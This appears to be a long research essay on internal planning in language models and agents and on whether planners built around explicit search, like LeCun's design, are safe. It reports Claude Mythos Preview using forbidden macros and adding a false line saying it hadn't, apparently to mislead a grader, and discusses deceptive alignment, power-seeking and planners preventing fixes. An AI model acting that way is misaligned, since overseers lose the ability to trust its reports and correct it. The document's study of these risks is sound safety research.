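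Maar and colleagues found signs of planning more widely, in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model. In one example, a first line ending in "wing" led Gemma2 9B to write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

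Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, though less well in those that rhymed worst. But this may only change the word that the model later attends to. Steering at the line break, which leaves the rhyme word unchanged, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This is consistent with Ma and Rui's result, because they didn't test Gemma2.

The studies seem to disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in the ending. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words carried some information about the rhyme.

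These results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's if the preparation happens mostly in the last few words. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" a very likely next word, even if the model had not represented that word when it began the line. Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme in Gemma2 9B matter mainly towards the end of the line.

The model size at which planning begins is less certain. Maar and colleagues could steer even the smallest models towards a different answer to a question, and the models changed "an" to "a" before writing the new noun. But each steering vector was the difference between questions about a noun that takes "an" and questions about one that takes "a", so it may have contained information about the article itself. Hanna and Ameisen's test held the other features fixed, so it is better evidence that a model chooses the article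 to fit the noun it plans to write.

### One future word or several plans

These experiments mostly track one planned word or rhyme at a time. A model could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by settling on "rabbit" through association and then writing text that leads to it, without comparing it with any alternatives. Bush and colleagues' checklist also requires the system to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences.

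Claude 3.5 Haiku had at least two candidate words, since features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. But the experiments didn't show that it worked out a line for each word and chose the better one. It may just have used the word whose feature was stronger.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how much models keep track of alternatives. They trained a network to compress each block of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then measured how much two codes reveal about each other. This quantity is the mutual information,

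$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where p(a,b) is how often codes a and b occur together. For example, A could summarise the activations before a model answers and B those for a correct answer it doesn't give. If each has two equally common codes and A always predicts B, the result is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is 0.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use. The amount varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. This is evidence that the activations contain information about alternatives, but a model can retain that information without scoring the alternatives. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

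### Looking further ahead

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for plans that extend beyond a phrase or a line. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories, then divided the stories into events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of an event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was.

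The story so far also contains clues about later events, so this doesn't mean the models had planned four events ahead. Jung and colleagues therefore trained predictors on the text alone. The probes on the activations clearly beat these predictors only for the next event.

They also steered one of the models, OLMo, with the direction that predicted changes in relationships. Strong steering raised or lowered the share of these events as intended, with some loss of quality. But they steered at every token, so they may have altered what the model was writing at each moment instead of a plan for later. In a smaller test, steering didn't have this effect on Gemma, even though probes could predict its next event at least as well as OLMo's.

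In agents, the evidence for longer plans comes mainly from probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B on a navigation task with four possible moves. After the model had written its reasoning, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66 per cent of the time. A probe on activations from before the reasoning correctly predicted all of the next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, while random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time.

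Random guessing is a weak comparison, since an agent crossing an open area will often repeat the same move. Still, the probes predicted sequences of up to four moves more accurately from activations after the written reasoning, but longer sequences more accurately from activations before it. This may be because the model starts with a rough idea of the whole route and then concentrates on the next few moves.

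### How many steps fit in one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle to test how far a model can work ahead without writing anything. The puzzle is a map with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model receives a list of the connections and has to name the first stop on the branch that leads to a given endpoint. All the branches look alike at the centre, so the model has to trace the connections.

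Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of one length and told it only the right first stop. A tiny network learned the task for branches of up to three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached seven with its written reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt. To count as reaching a length, a model only had to do reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

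Models that had learned on shorter branches could sometimes handle branches of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six steps did no better than guessing. Models taught to write out each step solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates. The main difficulty was therefore discovering the method from right and wrong answers alone.

Different training could raise the limit. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. Ordinary training also includes problems of many lengths, so the failure at six steps may be weak evidence of what large models learn in practice.

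The puzzle also requires comparing fewer alternatives than chess. A model can start at the endpoint and follow the only path back to the centre, and the tiny network's attention suggested it did this. Following one path for seven steps is much easier than searching seven moves deep in chess, where every move has several replies.

### Evidence from frontier models

Frontier systems, which can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, may plan internally more than the small open models in these studies. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning increased with model size, and the largest model whose features they studied had only 14 billion weights.

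They also suggest that training on existing text does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier output, so preparing for later words may help it more. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models to reason and act, but the experiments on articles and rhymes weren't designed to measure its effect.

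Anthropic researchers have studied the internals of some much more capable models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that turns activations into text. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true.

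The researchers repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. In one case, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

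This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. So Opus 4.6 also had information about the rhyme before it began the line, and that information influenced what it wrote. The success rate was lower than in the Haiku experiment, but this doesn't mean the newer model plans less, because the method was different and the plan may have been spread over several layers or tokens.

A more worrying example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview before its release. In one task, the model was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The model didn't write down its reasoning for this, but descriptions of its activations mentioned someone grading the work and referred to the false line as a way to mislead them.

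The descriptions can contain invented details, so they aren't a transcript of the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur over several tokens and checking them with other methods. They ran a causal test of a simpler case, in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward.

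The descriptions mentioned the reward and both kinds of answer, as if the model hadn't yet chosen. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token of the prompt, and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

This experiment comes closer than the rhymes to showing that a model chooses between options based on their consequences. The edit changed how the activations represented the reward but didn't specify which number to write, and the model's answer changed accordingly. But the choice took only one step, and the authors note that the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt. The model could have learned a general habit of giving whatever answer a prompt rewards, without predicting the result of each option. To show that a model searches among options, researchers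 would have to identify several possible actions in the activations, change the predicted result of one, and check whether the model switches to another.

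## Is a learned planner the same kind of thing as a programmed one?

A programmed tree search and the Sokoban agent can both find a way round a wall, but the search contains a list of board positions, while the agent contains 96 small maps on which activation rises and falls. Philosophers argued about a similar difference in the late 1980s, when neural networks became a rival to ordinary programs as a model of the human mind. Classicists held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer. Connectionists held that it consists of activation spreading through a network of simple units, which learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. If the classicists were right, a network that plans is just an unusual way of running a search program, and what we know about search programs applies to it.

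### Why classicists want symbols with parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known case for classicism. They point out that classicists and connectionists both believe in mental representations but disagree about their structure. In a classical system, a complex representation contains simpler ones as parts, and the system's operations respond to those parts.

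Fodor and Pylyshyn use the example of inferring "A" from "A and B". A classical machine needs only one rule for this, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The rule works however long P and Q are, because the expression "A and B" literally contains "A". In the simple network that Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and the first excites the second. The network reaches the same conclusion, but no part of the first node means "A". Researchers may label that node "A and B", but the label has no effect on what the network does. The network would need another connection to get from "C and D" to "C".

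They then argue that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think certain related things. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a separate node, a person could easily have one and lack the other, just as a tourist can learn one sentence from a phrase book and not the next.

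Plans can be systematic too. A planner that builds plans from separate steps can represent "push box A, then box B" if it can represent "push box B, then box A". So if a safety tester knows that such a planner can represent a guard locking a robot in a room, she can infer that it can also represent the robot locking the guard in, even if that has never happened. She can't make that inference about a system that is only partly systematic.

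*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their networks can't explain why thought is systematic, connectionists don't have an adequate theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by building structured symbols out of units, they only implement a classical system, as a computer's circuits implement its software. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't object to networks in that role. They noted that the VAX, a common computer of the time, was also a network of parts passing excitation to one another, although it worked by manipulating symbols.

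### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared the relation between symbols and networks to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball very well, but it only approximates the laws that govern the ball's particles. Similarly, he argued, symbols and rules can roughly describe what a network does, while the exact laws concern the activations of its units. A concept is a pattern across many units, and a single unit usually has no meaning that we could put into a word.

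He accepted that someone could write a symbolic program into a network, but denied that the networks connectionists cared about were like that. One of his examples was a game-playing program, which we can explain by dividing it into a part that generates moves and a part that evaluates them. Both parts are still about the game. On his view, a precise explanation of a network's intuitive play would have to go down to units that aren't about moves.

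If a symbolic description of a system is exact, as code is for a program, an engineer can use it to predict what the system will do and ignore the chips it runs on. If the description is only approximate, as "it searches for a route" may be for a learned network, her predictions will usually be right, but she will need the network's weights and activations to find out when they won't be.

Smolensky also expected that a system could start by following stored rules step by step and, with practice, turn them into connections that produced the answer directly. Something similar happened when Leela's network learned from the results of a search.

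Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, raised a different objection to the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that connectionists do without structured representations, but many researchers were already trying to build such representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

More recent evidence shows that a standard network can learn to be fairly systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with its own words and rules, so memorising one didn't help with the next. For example, "lug" might mean a blue dot and "lug fep" three blue dots. A learner who is then told that "dax" means a red dot should work out that "dax fep" means three red dots. On new languages,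 the network did about as well as people. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

A classicist can still object that the researchers chose the training to produce this ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why thought is always systematic, and showing that a network can be taught to be systematic doesn't explain that. The network also failed completely on standard tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than those it was trained on. And we can't tell from its answers alone whether it had learned to manipulate symbols internally, which would put it on the second side of the dilemma.

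Language models that reason in writing complicate another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They held that a classical machine can use more memory without changing its structure, because we can give it more tape, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. But a language model can write and reread more text with the same weights. Because this text consists of words that the model can recombine, the model in effect uses classical symbols as its working memory, although a network chooses each of them.

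### Three levels of description

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that change them. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Two calculators may both add, one using decimal digits and the other binary. They do the same computation with different algorithms, and an engineer could build either from cogs or transistors.

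Classicists and connectionists can agree that a network and a program compute the same thing and still disagree about whether the network's units are part of the algorithm, as Smolensky believed, or only part of its implementation.

Arguments about AI risk also belong to different levels. The theorem about power-seeking is at the computational level because it concerns only which outcomes an agent picks under different settings. The CoinRun result is too, since it holds regardless of what happened inside the agent. The argument about mesa-optimizers is at the algorithmic level because it requires both a search and a represented objective. The argument about hidden plans is partly at this level, but it also depends on whether overseers can read the representations.

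An argument at the computational level applies equally to any two systems that do the same thing. But it is hard to know whether two systems do the same thing, because they may match on every test and still differ in a new situation. To predict whether they will differ, we need to know their algorithms.

### The queen that comes out early

An algorithm can also pursue something that it doesn't represent anywhere. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement that it should bring its queen out early.

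In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked how a program could have such a tendency. The table lists four possibilities he considered and what an engineer could do about each.

| Why the queen comes out early | Does the program represent this goal? | How an engineer could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A general rule makes the program set itself the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece, which is the queen | Yes, while it runs | Change the rule or delete the goal |
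| The code contains an instruction to move the queen early | No, it only carries out the instruction | Delete the instruction |
| The program considers weaker pieces first, but it values aggression so highly that it rejects nearly all their opening moves | No | Change the scoring or the order |
| The program fights for the centre, and good opponents respond in ways that force the queen out | No | Change the tactics |

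The second row depends on a distinction between representing a rule and executing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't represent a rule about stretching. Similarly, a chess program can execute an instruction without being able to reason from it or check it against evidence. Cummins concludes that the programmer, not the program, believed the queen should come out early.

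All four are ordinary programs, so a planner can have a tendency that appears nowhere in its code, even if engineers wrote every line. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly argue that a classical system has to represent the data it works on, but its rules can be wired in without being written down anywhere.

Trained networks have similar tendencies. The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes resembles the third row, because it comes from the order in which the network completes its routes. The CoinRun agent's success at collecting coins in training resembles the fourth row, because the coin was always where the agent was already going.

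Such tendencies can do harm, and an inspector who looks only for a stated goal will miss them. But they are less flexible than a goal that a planner represents and uses to compare plans. If a pawn blocks the queen, the program in the first row could look for a way to move the pawn. The program in the third row wouldn't do this to get the queen out, because that isn't one of its goals. For the same reason, a system that only tends to stay switched on is less worrying than one that can use staying switched on as a goal.

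### Can one belief cause one action?

In the argument about deceptive alignment, a system behaves well *because* it believes someone is watching. This assumes that the system has such a belief and that the belief can affect its behaviour separately from everything else it knows.

We make the same assumption about people. Suppose Alice wants to send some email and talk to her research assistant, and either would be a reason to go to her office. If she goes, we assume she may have gone for only one of these reasons. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, called this assumption propositional modularity. It means that beliefs and desires are separate states with meanings, and that each can play its own part in causing behaviour.

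They argued that some networks don't work this way. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true (output above 0.9) or false (output below 0.1). It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which had been in its training. They then trained Network B on the same statements and one more. The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of Network B held the extra statement, whereas a database would have stored it as a single new record.

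Each connection in these networks helped to store many statements at once, so Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have fur had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we normally think of them don't exist, but they didn't claim that it does.

Their conclusion applies only to networks in which information is widely spread and the hidden units have no clear meaning of their own. The networks examined since then fit this description only partly. Many of the Sokoban agent's channels have a clear meaning, and when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it switched to "habit". A network can have information mixed together in its weights and still produce separate patterns in its activations.

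But "rabbit" is only a concept, and Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An overseer who knows the full statement also needs to know whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it, because a system that predicts a war is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

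Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term aim he calls thought logging, which means recording an AI system's most important goals, beliefs and probabilities as it runs. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

To fill in such a log, researchers have to decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence from philosophical theories of meaning. The first is information, which means that the state reliably occurs when something is true, and a probe tests for this. The second is use, which means that the state leads to behaviour that would make sense if that thing were true, and testing for it takes a causal intervention. He cites a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could detect whether a black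 piece was on a given square. When researchers changed the activations to indicate a white piece instead, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

Experiments on language models have had more mixed results. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its travel advice for seeing the tower was then to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. It had apparently learned something less than a complete, separate belief, and the failure looks like being able to handle "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

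Most probes also find only what researchers thought to look for, so they can't produce a log of unexpected goals. The written descriptions of Claude's activations come closer, because nobody has to specify the content beforehand, but they aren't yet reliable enough for such a log.

### A search tree beside the Sokoban agent

Suppose two corridors seem to lead from a box to its target, but one ends in a wall. A typical search program starts from the current position and works out the positions that each possible push would lead to. It stores every position separately, with the moves that led to it. A line of code checks whether all the boxes are on targets. If one sequence of moves reaches a dead end, the program goes back and tries another.

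On most ordinary levels, the Sokoban agent's spreading activation does the same job as a programmed planner. The algorithms are also partly the same, since both build possible routes out of single pushes, use some knowledge of where a push moves a box, and drop routes that fail. The agent extends routes from both ends, so it is closest to two-way search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal until the two halves meet.

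The two systems differ most in how well an engineer can separate their parts. In the program, they can replace the goal test or the scoring rule without changing the rules of movement. The network scores a route by the strength of activation along it. The same kernels both predict where a box will go and extend its route, so changing one of these functions will usually change the other.

An engineer can read the program's objective because its goal test accepts or rejects any board position she gives it. Researchers haven't found anything equivalent inside the agent.

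They also fail differently outside the range of levels used in training. On a much larger board, the program's rules are still correct, although it may run out of time or memory. The agent's routes faded on long zigzags. Only the parts that engineers wrote have the program's advantage, so a tree search with a learned value function can apply the rules perfectly and still misjudge every unfamiliar position it reaches.

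The agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Its plans have some structure, because each arrow combines a direction with a square, and the network can put the same arrow on any square. But the engineers built in this regularity by making the network apply the same kernels everywhere. The network learned a separate set of channels for each direction, and it represents some things a list of moves could express less well than others. Its map often doesn't show which box to push first, whereas a list has to specify the order.

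Smolensky's account fits this agent better. "It searches for a route" is a good approximation of what the agent does, and its weights explain exceptions such as the fading routes. Some of its channels are easier to interpret than he expected single units to be, but this is a smaller disagreement with his account. A map can also serve as a plan. Chalmers proposes including map-like representations in a thought log even though they aren't structured like sentences.

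### Which safety claims carry over

If the programmed search and the trained agent worked in a warehouse instead of a puzzle, the argument about power-seeking would apply to both, and so would the warning that a planner can get past unfamiliar obstacles. Both claims require that the system can predict the relevant consequences and choose its actions accordingly, but it doesn't need a tree, a list of symbols or a separate scoring function to do so. Researchers have to test whether a learned planner can do this in the relevant situations, because its planning may break down there.

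Claims that assume a planner judges every plan by a fixed objective carry over less well to learned planners. If engineers know a programmed planner's objective and world model, they can work out which of two plans it will prefer. A learned planner like the Sokoban agent may pursue a goal in most situations without ranking its options consistently, so predictions that assume perfect consistency will sometimes be wrong.

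Safety measures that depend on a planner having separable parts don't carry over from programmed planners to learned ones without further evidence. An engineer can limit or record a program's search because she knows where it is in the code. To do the same with a trained network, she would first have to show that it has corresponding parts and that changing them has the effect she expects.

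## Is a system with a built-in planner safe by design?

Engineers can record or limit a search they wrote themselves. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build far more capable AI around such a search and argues that this would also make it safe. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training developers give a language model to improve its behaviour. It changes what the model tends to do, but it doesn't add a step that checks each action before the model takes it.

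### Task costs and guardrail costs

LeCun's design has separate modules, which he first described in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

| Module | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Learned |
| World model | Predicts the states that a series of actions would lead to | Learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Computes the system's immediate "discomfort" as a single number | Engineers; training can't change it |
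| Critic | Estimates future discomfort | Learned |
| Actor | Looks for the series of actions with the lowest cost | Programmed search, from which it can learn shortcuts |
| Short-term memory | Stores past states and their costs | Engineers |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Learned, by a method still to be found |

To act, the system estimates the present state ŝ₀ and imagines a series of actions. The world model predicts the state that follows each one, ŝ₁, ŝ₂ and so on up to ŝ_T. A task cost measures how far the last state is from the goal, and a guardrail cost measures how dangerous each state along the way is. The actor then searches for the actions that minimise the total:

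$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat s_t)$$

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and picks the route with the lowest total penalty. Each minute of travel adds 1. The short route takes three minutes but goes through a crowded waiting room, for which the guardrail adds 10. The long route takes eight minutes and has no people on it. The totals are 13 and 8, so the robot takes the long route.

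LeCun points out that this is the same as model predictive control, a method engineers already use to run machinery. The search can use any standard technique, including the tree search in AlphaZero. Where the future is uncertain, the planner can plan for the average case or the worst case. For long tasks, he proposes several levels of planning, with guardrails at every level. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the high-level plan is to go to the airport, a lower-level plan is to take a taxi there, and the lowest-level plan covers the steps down to the street.

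LeCun's argument for safety rests on a contrast with language models. He reasons that if each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which is wrong for models that find and correct their own errors partway through a long chain of thought. His other complaint, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that a language model has no separate objective that engineers can read or replace, so they can only train it on more examples and hope that it behaves well in cases the examples don't cover.

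Yann LeCun disagrees with Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared a Turing Award and who would rather build advanced AI without goals of its own. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun replied that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that AI systems should have goals and should be unable to do anything except fulfil them within the guardrails. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said of such systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

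The equation supports a narrower claim, that the system will choose whichever plan it has found with the lowest predicted cost. Even the guardrail is only a cost in this version, so a large enough task cost can outweigh it. If the medicine is urgent and each minute adds 3 to the cost instead of 1, the short route totals 19 and the long one 24, so the robot goes through the crowd. LeCun also describes guardrails as constraints that the system must obey. Engineers could build them that way by making the planner reject every plan it expects to cross a limit. The robot could then never accept an expected collision to save time, but sometimes no plan would pass, and the engineers would have to decide what the robot does then.

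### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company founded to develop this approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports a $1.03 billion bet on the approach. AMI Labs states that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses.

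By late 2026, the company had published far more about world models than about guardrails. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun presented V-JEPA 2, which learned from a million hours of unlabelled video and which researchers have adapted to plan a robot's movements. He also showed DINO-WM, a planner that takes a picture of the desired result and searches for actions that it predicts will lead to something close to it. The diagram of DINO-WM has one cost function, the distance to the target. Guardrail cost functions appear only in his general diagrams of the architecture. Both systems predate the company. A newer world model, LeWorldModel, appeared in March 2026.

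In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and didn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). So nobody has yet tested the guardrail proposal on the kind of system it is meant for. LeCun himself wasn't worried when Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), after several incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' wishes.

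### Can anyone write the costs?

The most detailed reply to the 2022 paper is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published in May 2023. Byrnes accepts that the design could lead to capable AI, and even to friendly AI. But the system's motives would come from the intrinsic cost module, and the 2022 paper describes that module's contents in only a few sentences.

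The paper's suggested costs include hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity, and some of these work against human control. A planner that is penalized for a low battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to make sure it can recharge without their permission. The power-seeking argument therefore also applies to a programmed planner with an objective that engineers chose.

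Byrnes argues that removing those three costs wouldn't be enough to make the system safe. The system may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives a planner similar reasons to gain resources. Treating the system well wouldn't be enough either. People respond to kindness partly because they have social motives, and a planner would have those only if someone built them in.

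LeCun's paper proposes social costs, such as feeling good when nearby people are happy. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would implement one. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers could train a network to predict these ratings, freeze its weights and put it inside the cost module.

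The robot might then score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them a constant supply of heroin. They would be near the robot, apparently happy and free of pain, and they might thank it. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would. He admits that the frozen network is his own guess at what LeCun had in mind.

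Two learned parts have to judge situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to rate new scenes as its human raters would, and the critic has to predict the cost of untried plans. Mistakes in the frozen network are an outer alignment problem, because the cost differs from what the engineers intended. Mistakes in the critic are an inner alignment problem, even though engineers wrote the search. Freezing the cost module stops training from corrupting it but also preserves its existing mistakes.

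Another AI safety researcher, Roman Leventov, offers one answer in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He proposes adding a module called the Altruism Controller, which would record how much social and selfish costs usually contribute to a plan. For example, a selfish cost such as battery use might normally decide how a robot moves its arm, but not how it organises a household's day. If selfish costs dominated a plan of the second kind, the controller would make the system reconsider it. Leventov also suggests adding learned components to the critic to check plans against ethics, science and other disciplines.

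Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, but adds that other practical approaches to alignment offer no guarantee either. Byrnes replies that he still has no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinions counted. The extra modules would have to learn the same kind of judgement that made the original cost hard to specify, so they add a second check but don't remove the problem.

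LeCun's more general answer to the demand for a solution in advance is to compare AI to turbojets and cars, which became reliable through continual refinement instead of one breakthrough. This fairly describes how engineers improve a jet engine controller, whose world model includes temperatures and pressures but not the engineers themselves. Byrnes agrees in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that developers can correct bad behaviour as long as a system is confined to a narrow setting. One of his examples is a program, evolved to win noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, that learned to request squares so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. The programmer could simply fix that. A planner that understands people could predict the fix and try to prevent it, so refinement gets harder as the system becomes more useful.

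Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about the alternative, today's language models. Byrnes considers them less dangerous in this respect, because most of their behaviour comes from imitating people, who often care about one another. LeCun thinks imitation is why they can't be trusted. Both may be right in their criticisms, Byrnes of systems with a built-in planner and LeCun of language models.

### How search finds mistakes

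A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score, so it selects for plans that its evaluation scores too highly as well as for good plans.

Suppose a delivery planner compares routes that all really take 60 minutes, and its estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. The routes are equally good, so the winner is simply the one with the most flattering error. For n routes with independent errors, the average size of that error is

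$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{\,n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 errors all fall below x. The middle column of the table gives the result.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner | Chance of meeting a flaw that affects 1 plan in 100,000 |
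|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 99.995% |

If s is 10 minutes, the route that looks fastest out of 1,000 will appear to take about 28 minutes but will really take 60. Choosing it is no worse than choosing another route, since they all take as long, but anyone relying on the estimate will arrive about 32 minutes later than expected.

In practice, some routes are faster than others, so search does help. If the true times also vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, half of the fastest-looking route's apparent advantage is real. The fastest-looking of 1,000 routes will appear to take about 14 minutes and will really take about 37, still well below the average of 60. Errors of this kind make a planner overconfident, but they don't make more search harmful.

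The last column describes a more dangerous kind of error. Suppose one plan in 100,000 has an odd feature that makes the evaluation give it a huge score, however bad the plan is. A planner that tries 10 plans will almost never find such a plan, but one that tries a million almost certainly will. Engineers who test the evaluation on 1,000 random plans will probably see nothing wrong.

The same applies to guardrails. If a guardrail recognises 99.99 per cent of a million possible plans that would injure someone, it misses 100. If injuring someone would make the task easier, one of those 100 may score best on the planner's full objective, and the planner will then pick it. The 99.99 per cent is a success rate on typical plans, so it doesn't measure how well the guardrail works on the plans the planner chooses, which aren't typical.

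Byrnes calls this problem adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary. In one of his examples, a robot that likes seeing happy people starts making films of them and discovers that a certain texture in the picture produces an extremely high score. Researchers already get similar results with image classifiers. To maximise a classifier's score, they adjust a picture along the gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest, and get bizarre patterns instead of a clear photograph of the object. LeCun recommends gradients as one way for his planner to search. The gradient can lead such a planner to a flaw in its scoring, so it doesn't have to find one by chance.

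Engineers could add a penalty for plans unlike those in the training data. Byrnes thinks this would work but would also prevent the planner from inventing anything, since invention requires unfamiliar plans. He expects developers to reduce the penalty until the problem comes back, because invention is a large part of the reason for building a planner. But the drawback may matter very little for a machine that only has to keep a chemical process running.

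### What stays learned

LeCun's design leaves the world model to training, and a guardrail can only respond to what the world model predicts. MuZero, which combines a programmed tree search with a learned model, shows how little such a model may need to represent. Its training compares three kinds of prediction with what actually happened, over five imagined steps. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

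$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_k, r_k) + \ell^{v}(z_k, v_k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_k, p_k)\Big]$$

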